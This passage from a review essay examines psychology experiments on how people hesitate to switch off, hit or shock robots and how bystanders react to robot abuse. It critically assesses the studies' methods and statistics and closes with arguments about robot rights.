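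Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people were confused by a sudden emotional outburst from a machine that had only been recording answers. Participants liked the social robot better, and those who liked it better felt more stress afterwards, but liking did not explain how long they took to switch it off. The average times exclude people who left the robot on, who were presumably the most reluctant, so they understate reluctance in the conditions where the robot objected.

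### What hesitation measures

Friendliness had opposite effects in the two switch-off experiments. People took longer to switch off the iCat when it was agreeable, but they were quicker to switch off a Nao that objected if it had behaved socially. Both results make sense if people hesitate for several reasons, and the best evidence that they do comes from interviews.

In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) gave people in Glasgow about ten minutes with Pepper, a 120-centimetre-tall humanoid robot, then handed them a metal mallet and told them to hit it hard on the head. The experimenter said that the robot would break safely and be easy to repair, and answered any protest by saying that this was just part of the experiment. She stopped participants as soon as they stood up to hit the robot. All but three agreed to hit it.

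Riddoch and Cross analysed interviews with 65 of the participants, aged 18 to 83. In describing their thoughts, 30 said they had needed time to take in the strange request, 25 had worried about the cost, and 18 had been thinking about the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen were worried that the robot might react. Sixteen felt some connection with it, and 33 spoke of it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Sympathy is probably part of hesitation, and Riddoch and Cross cite an earlier experiment in which more empathic people took longer to hit a robot bug. But people may also hesitate because they are confused or afraid of a repair bill, so we cannot tell from the length of a delay alone whether someone felt sympathy.

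The interviews also help with a question the 2005 experiment left open, which is whether its participants obeyed because they did not care about the robot or despite caring. In Glasgow, 37 of the 65 said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but had agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. One of them said she would have refused if the experimenter had asked her to do it at home with her own robot. Others felt nothing, and five were looking forward to smashing something supposedly shatterproof. There can evidently be a lot of reluctance even when everyone complies, although some of it here was about waste and expense more than the robot itself.

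### Orders and choices

The experiments differ most in how much pressure the experimenter applied:

| Experiment | What the experimenter did | Participants who complied or chose to act |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking a robot in 2005 | Stayed in the room and urged up to three times | 20 of 20 |
| Hammering a Microbug (Bartneck and Hu) | Gave the order in person and repeated it | 25 of 25 |
| Hitting Pepper (Riddoch and Cross) | Gave the order in person and answered protests | All but 3 |
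| Switching off a begging iCat (Bartneck and colleagues) | Gave one order by walkie-talkie | 38 of 38 |
| Switching off an objecting Nao (Horstmann and colleagues) | Offered a choice over a loudspeaker | 30 of 43 |
| Switching off a silent Nao (Horstmann and colleagues) | Offered a choice over a loudspeaker | 41 of 42 |

The experiments with the iCat and the objecting Nao offer the most informative comparison, since both robots pleaded to stay on and neither experimenter was in the room. All 38 of the iCat's participants switched it off, compared with 30 of the Nao's 43. If the two groups had been equally willing, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Only the iCat's participants had been told that they would be erasing a personality forever, which should have made them less willing to switch the robot off. The most likely reason for the difference is that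 they were told to do it, while the Nao's participants were only allowed to.

Other explanations are possible, though. The experiments took place about a decade apart and used different robots, pleas and switches. The choice in the Nao experiment was also not entirely clear to participants. When asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), they gave an average answer of 2.9. More of them might have left the robot on if the experimenter had said plainly that either decision was fine.

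Milgram's results with a human victim also suggest that orders matter, since almost no teacher gave the maximum shock when free to choose the level. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with a robot victim, randomly assigning participants to hear "You must" or "If you like" and keeping everything else the same. Until someone does, the total obedience in the 2005 experiment is poor evidence of what people would do to a robot without orders.

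Researchers in New Zealand came fairly close to such a test by letting people decide how severely to punish a robot. Participants taught a Nao to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, and after each mistake they chose how much energy to allow it, from 0 to 100. They tended to be milder with a real robot in the laboratory than with an animated one online, except when they had been put in charge of the answers and had also watched a video mentioning the dangers of robots. This pattern is hard to trust because the laboratory and online groups contained different kinds of people, several of the effects were close to the limit of significance, and the video had not made people report feeling more threatened.

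In a simpler experiment by Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, participants could either shake a robot hard or do a boring task. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most had no problem with shaking the robot when it was silent, but chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds. Unlike a few seconds of hesitation, this choice meant putting up with something unpleasant to avoid shaking the robot. Participants might still have been avoiding an unpleasant noise rather than protecting the robot from harm, and an alarm that made an equally unpleasant noise when shaken would be a useful comparison.

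## How people react when they see a robot mistreated

People who hurt a robot on an experimenter's orders may feel sorry for it, but because they obey anyway, their behavior doesn't show how much sympathy they feel. Researchers can measure sympathy separately by studying people who only watch someone else mistreat a robot, since they have no orders to follow.

### Videos of a tortured dinosaur

For *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany showed forty people two short videos of Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* describes both videos. In one, a human hand stroked Pleo, which purred and wagged its tail. In the other, the same hand beat the robot, wrapped its head in plastic and strangled it with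 a makeshift noose while it roared and flailed.

Participants showed more physiological arousal, measured by skin conductance, during the torture video. They also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings afterwards, and expressed concern for the robot. Those who had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it.

The participants' arousal alone is weak evidence of sympathy, because a roaring, thrashing toy is more exciting to watch than a purring one even if nobody cares what happens to it. Their own reports are better evidence. But all the videos showed a robot, so the experiment could not compare people's concern for Pleo with their concern for a person.

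The group's next experiment added a human victim. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. The participants watched videos of someone treating a woman, the robot Pleo and a green box either affectionately or violently. The woman and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. The press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), based its headline on this similarity, but it reports the similarity for the affectionate videos, while the conference abstract reports it for the violent ones.

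People felt more concern for a woman than for a robot when they saw each treated violently, according to two accounts. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) reports that the right putamen, a brain region that helps to process emotion, responded more strongly to violence against the woman. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reports that participants also expressed some empathy for the robot in questionnaires, but more for the woman.

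The videos of the green box were meant to show brain activity when the victim is a mere object, but The Verge reports that activity during them did not differ significantly from activity during the other videos. One participant had felt sympathy during the violent box video because the torturer seemed to be hurting her own hand. If a box, a toy dinosaur and a woman all produce similar activity, then similar responses to the dinosaur and the woman are not much evidence of empathy for robots. With only 14 people, the scans could also have missed real differences.

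Later brain studies have given mixed results:

- Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults who looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some of them in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of the brain's response was stronger for painful pictures of either kind of hand. The earlier part was stronger only for human hands, but the test of that difference between human and robot fell just short of significance.
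- Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 adults photographs of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing them. They found no significant difference in brain response between human and robot pain, even though participants rated the two differently.

Cross and colleagues came closest to the subject of the Eindhoven experiment. They scanned the brains of 26 students who watched a woman and a palm-sized toy robot called Cozmo apparently receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation to the head. The students then took a Cozmo home for five days, were told to spend at least half an hour a day with it, and returned for a second scan. The researchers had expected the brain's responses to the woman and the robot to overlap more after this, but the overlap did not increase, and neither did the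 response to the robot's apparent pain. Ten minutes with Pleo had not changed people's sympathy either. It is therefore doubtful that the Eindhoven participants would have spared their robot if they had spent a little more time with it.

### Bystanders who could step in

People can feel sorry for a robot in a video without having to act. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) gave people a chance to intervene in person. Each of 48 participants learned Braille letters on a tablet alongside a 24-year-old man who was pretending to be another participant, while the robot Cozmo sat behind the tablet. The experimenter left the room so that her authority would not influence the participants. Whenever the man gave a wrong answer, he mistreated the robot, starting with insults such as "stupid toy" and going on to lift it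 up, shake it and finally knock it over.

Of the 48 participants, 45 set the robot upright again. Of these, 38 did so in front of the man, after an average of about seven seconds, and the other seven waited until he had left the room. Twenty-seven participants said something to discourage him, such as asking why he was angry, but nobody told him outright to stop. Some explained that it was not their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object.

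Setting the robot upright is not necessarily a sign of sympathy, since most people would also pick up a lamp that someone had knocked over. Tan and colleagues did not include such an object for comparison, but they asked participants for their reasons. The most common was feeling bad for the robot, with 18 responses. Fourteen responses were about wanting the robot to work, 11 about the abuse not seeming right, 10 about the good of the experiment, and 9 about damage, with one participant writing, "I don't have robot repair money." Riddoch and Cross found much the same mixture of pity and practical worry among people who had agreed to hit Pepper with a mallet. Nineteen of the 21 people who said they had not intervened had set the robot upright, so evidently many of them did not think of this as defending a victim.

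The researchers also varied how the robot responded to abuse. It ignored the man, went blank for 15 seconds, or acted sad and then angry. The response did not significantly affect how many people intervened, though each version had only eight participants. People were more distressed when the robot shut down than when it showed emotion, and some found its angry noises annoying. An emotional display therefore does not always help a robot, although a Nao robot's plea had persuaded some people to leave it switched on.

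### Judging the same abuse of a human and a robot

Tan and colleagues had no human victim, for ethical reasons. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, found a way around this problem. In 2019 the film company Corridor Digital released a video in which men torment a computer-generated version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The robot's movements came from a human actor whom the men had really been shoving around. The company gave the researchers both versions, so they had footage of the same abuse with a human and a robot victim.

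The researchers cut each version of the video into 16 clips. In the first 14, the men insult, taunt, kick and shoot at the victim. In the last two, the victim fights back. Participants recruited online saw either the human or the robot version and rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7). The final analysis included 127 people, of whom 59 saw the human version and 68 the robot version.

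People rated the abuse of the human 2.40 on average and the abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant (p = .275). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so any difference in the average is probably small, though this does not prove that people judge the two equally. Opinions about the robot varied more (standard deviation 0.80, compared with 0.49 for the human).

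The researchers had excluded 39 people who found the clips unrealistic or had already seen the video. These people were generally less inclined to attribute human qualities to non-human things, so excluding them may have made the ratings look more alike. With everyone included, the abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable (2.61 compared with 2.41), but this difference was not quite significant either (p = .076).

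When the victims fought back, participants found retaliation by the human more acceptable (3.74) than the same retaliation by the robot (2.99), because they saw the robot's behaviour as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves, a view many people also hold about animals.

Bartneck and Keijsers also use this result to choose between two explanations for the similar ratings of abuse. People may have seen the robot as human-like, or they may have thought bullying wrong whoever the victim is. Bartneck and Keijsers prefer the first, since people who objected to violence as such should have judged the two victims' retaliation alike. This argument is weak because the same men attack in the 14 abuse clips and only the victim changes, whereas in the last two clips the attacker changes. Someone who judges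 an act by the character of whoever commits it could rate the men the same in both versions and still think worse of a violent robot than of a man defending himself.

Bartneck reported in 2005 that people would treat a robot much worse than a human being, but 15 years later he found that people thought mistreating either was about equally wrong. The two results are compatible because people may carry out an act they disapprove of. Milgram had already shown this with a human victim, when far more people gave the maximum shock than students who read about his experiment had expected. Bartneck and Keijsers say that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than robot abuse, and the experiment with shocks may have done so too.

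People may have obeyed orders to shock a robot so much more readily than orders to shock a man because they object to the two acts on different grounds. Shocking a man is wrong mainly because it hurts him, and it hurts him just as much if the shocks are for science. If kicking a robot is wrong mainly because it is a nasty thing to do, a respectable purpose could remove most of the objection. The men in the clips were bullies, while the Eindhoven participants thought they were training an algorithm for its developers. Researchers could test this by showing people a session like the one in Eindhoven, with and without the cover story, and asking how wrong the shocks were.

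### The uncanny valley

Bartneck and colleagues planned to follow their 2005 experiment with more human-like robots, and named the *uncanny valley* as a question to investigate. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori hypothesised in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and become unsettling. According to the hypothesis, people like them again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The "valley" is the dip in a graph of liking against human likeness. The usual explanation is that a human-like appearance leads people to expect human behaviour, and mechanical movement violates that expectation.

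People might care less about an abused robot if it repels them, or they might want to protect it anyway. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They showed 201 adults one of three 35-second videos from the internet and used software to analyse their faces through their webcams. The participants then rated the robot and their own feelings.

| Robot | What people did to it | Perceived human likeness | Self-reported anger | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
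|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | Broke off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | Kicked and pushed it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported about the same anger at the mistreatment of the two-legged robot and the humanoid, and significantly less at the mistreatment of the spider. Their faces showed the most anger over the two-legged robot, which they also found the most uncanny. Yang and colleagues conclude that the uncanny valley increases people's urge to protect a robot.

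The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Viewers rated the two-legged robot 0.39 points eerier than the humanoid, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.85) includes zero. The two robots did differ significantly on a second measure of uncanniness, how far the robot sent shivers down people's spines. But viewers did not see the humanoid as significantly more human-like than the two-legged robot, so it is unclear whether the two belong at different points on Mori's graph. The valley is also supposed to lie close to full human likeness, and neither robot would pass for a person. The facial results must come from a minority of viewers, because an average of 0.42 expressions means that at least 58% of those who watched the two-legged robot showed none.

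A more basic problem is that each robot appeared in only one video and the abuse differed between videos, so the robot's appearance is only one possible cause of the anger. Several viewers thought that breaking the legs off one robot, one by one, was a test of whether it could still walk. In the other two videos, people laughed as they kicked and pushed the robots, and viewers may have been angry at the laughter. The clips that Bartneck and Keijsers used avoid this problem because the abuse was the same in both versions. A similar set with several computer-generated robots in the actor's place would be a much better test of appearance.

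### Who is wronged?

Sympathy for a robot is not evidence that the robot can suffer, since people also feel for characters in novels. But many people think there is something wrong with tormenting a machine, and one can defend that view without supposing the machine feels anything.

Bartneck and Keijsers cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that abusing a robot can be immoral because of what it expresses about the abuser's character. On this view, enjoying kicking a robot reflects badly on a person even if no one is hurt. Bartneck and Keijsers add that abusing robots might encourage people to treat humans the same way. That claim needs separate evidence, since people who are cruel to robots may have been cruel to begin with, and none of these experiments followed participants to find out.

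In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk deny that robots could have rights. They see robots as artefacts through which people deal with one another, so mistreating a robot does it no injustice, though it may be unjust to people connected with it. They also argue that the debate about robot rights distracts from the harms machines do to people, such as biased decisions, exploitation of workers and loss of privacy.

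Someone could accept both arguments, since a person can behave badly toward a thing without wronging it. The argument from character is much weaker against the Eindhoven participants than against the men in the Atlas clips, because the participants did not choose to hurt the robot for fun. If the report of their compassion is right, some of them disliked doing it.

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed how the same 201 people who watched the three robot videos answered questions about right and wrong. Many who saw the spider-like robot called it just a machine and thought that property law protected it well enough. Those who saw the other two robots more often criticised the people in the video, and one participant asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

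Even these viewers disagreed about whether the law should protect robots. The researchers scored participants by how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, and split the sample at the median score. Among the 68 people with lower scores who had seen the two-legged or humanoid robot, roughly 40% supported some form of legal protection and 60% opposed it. Those with higher scores often supported protection only if robots become sentient or people start to accept them as family members.
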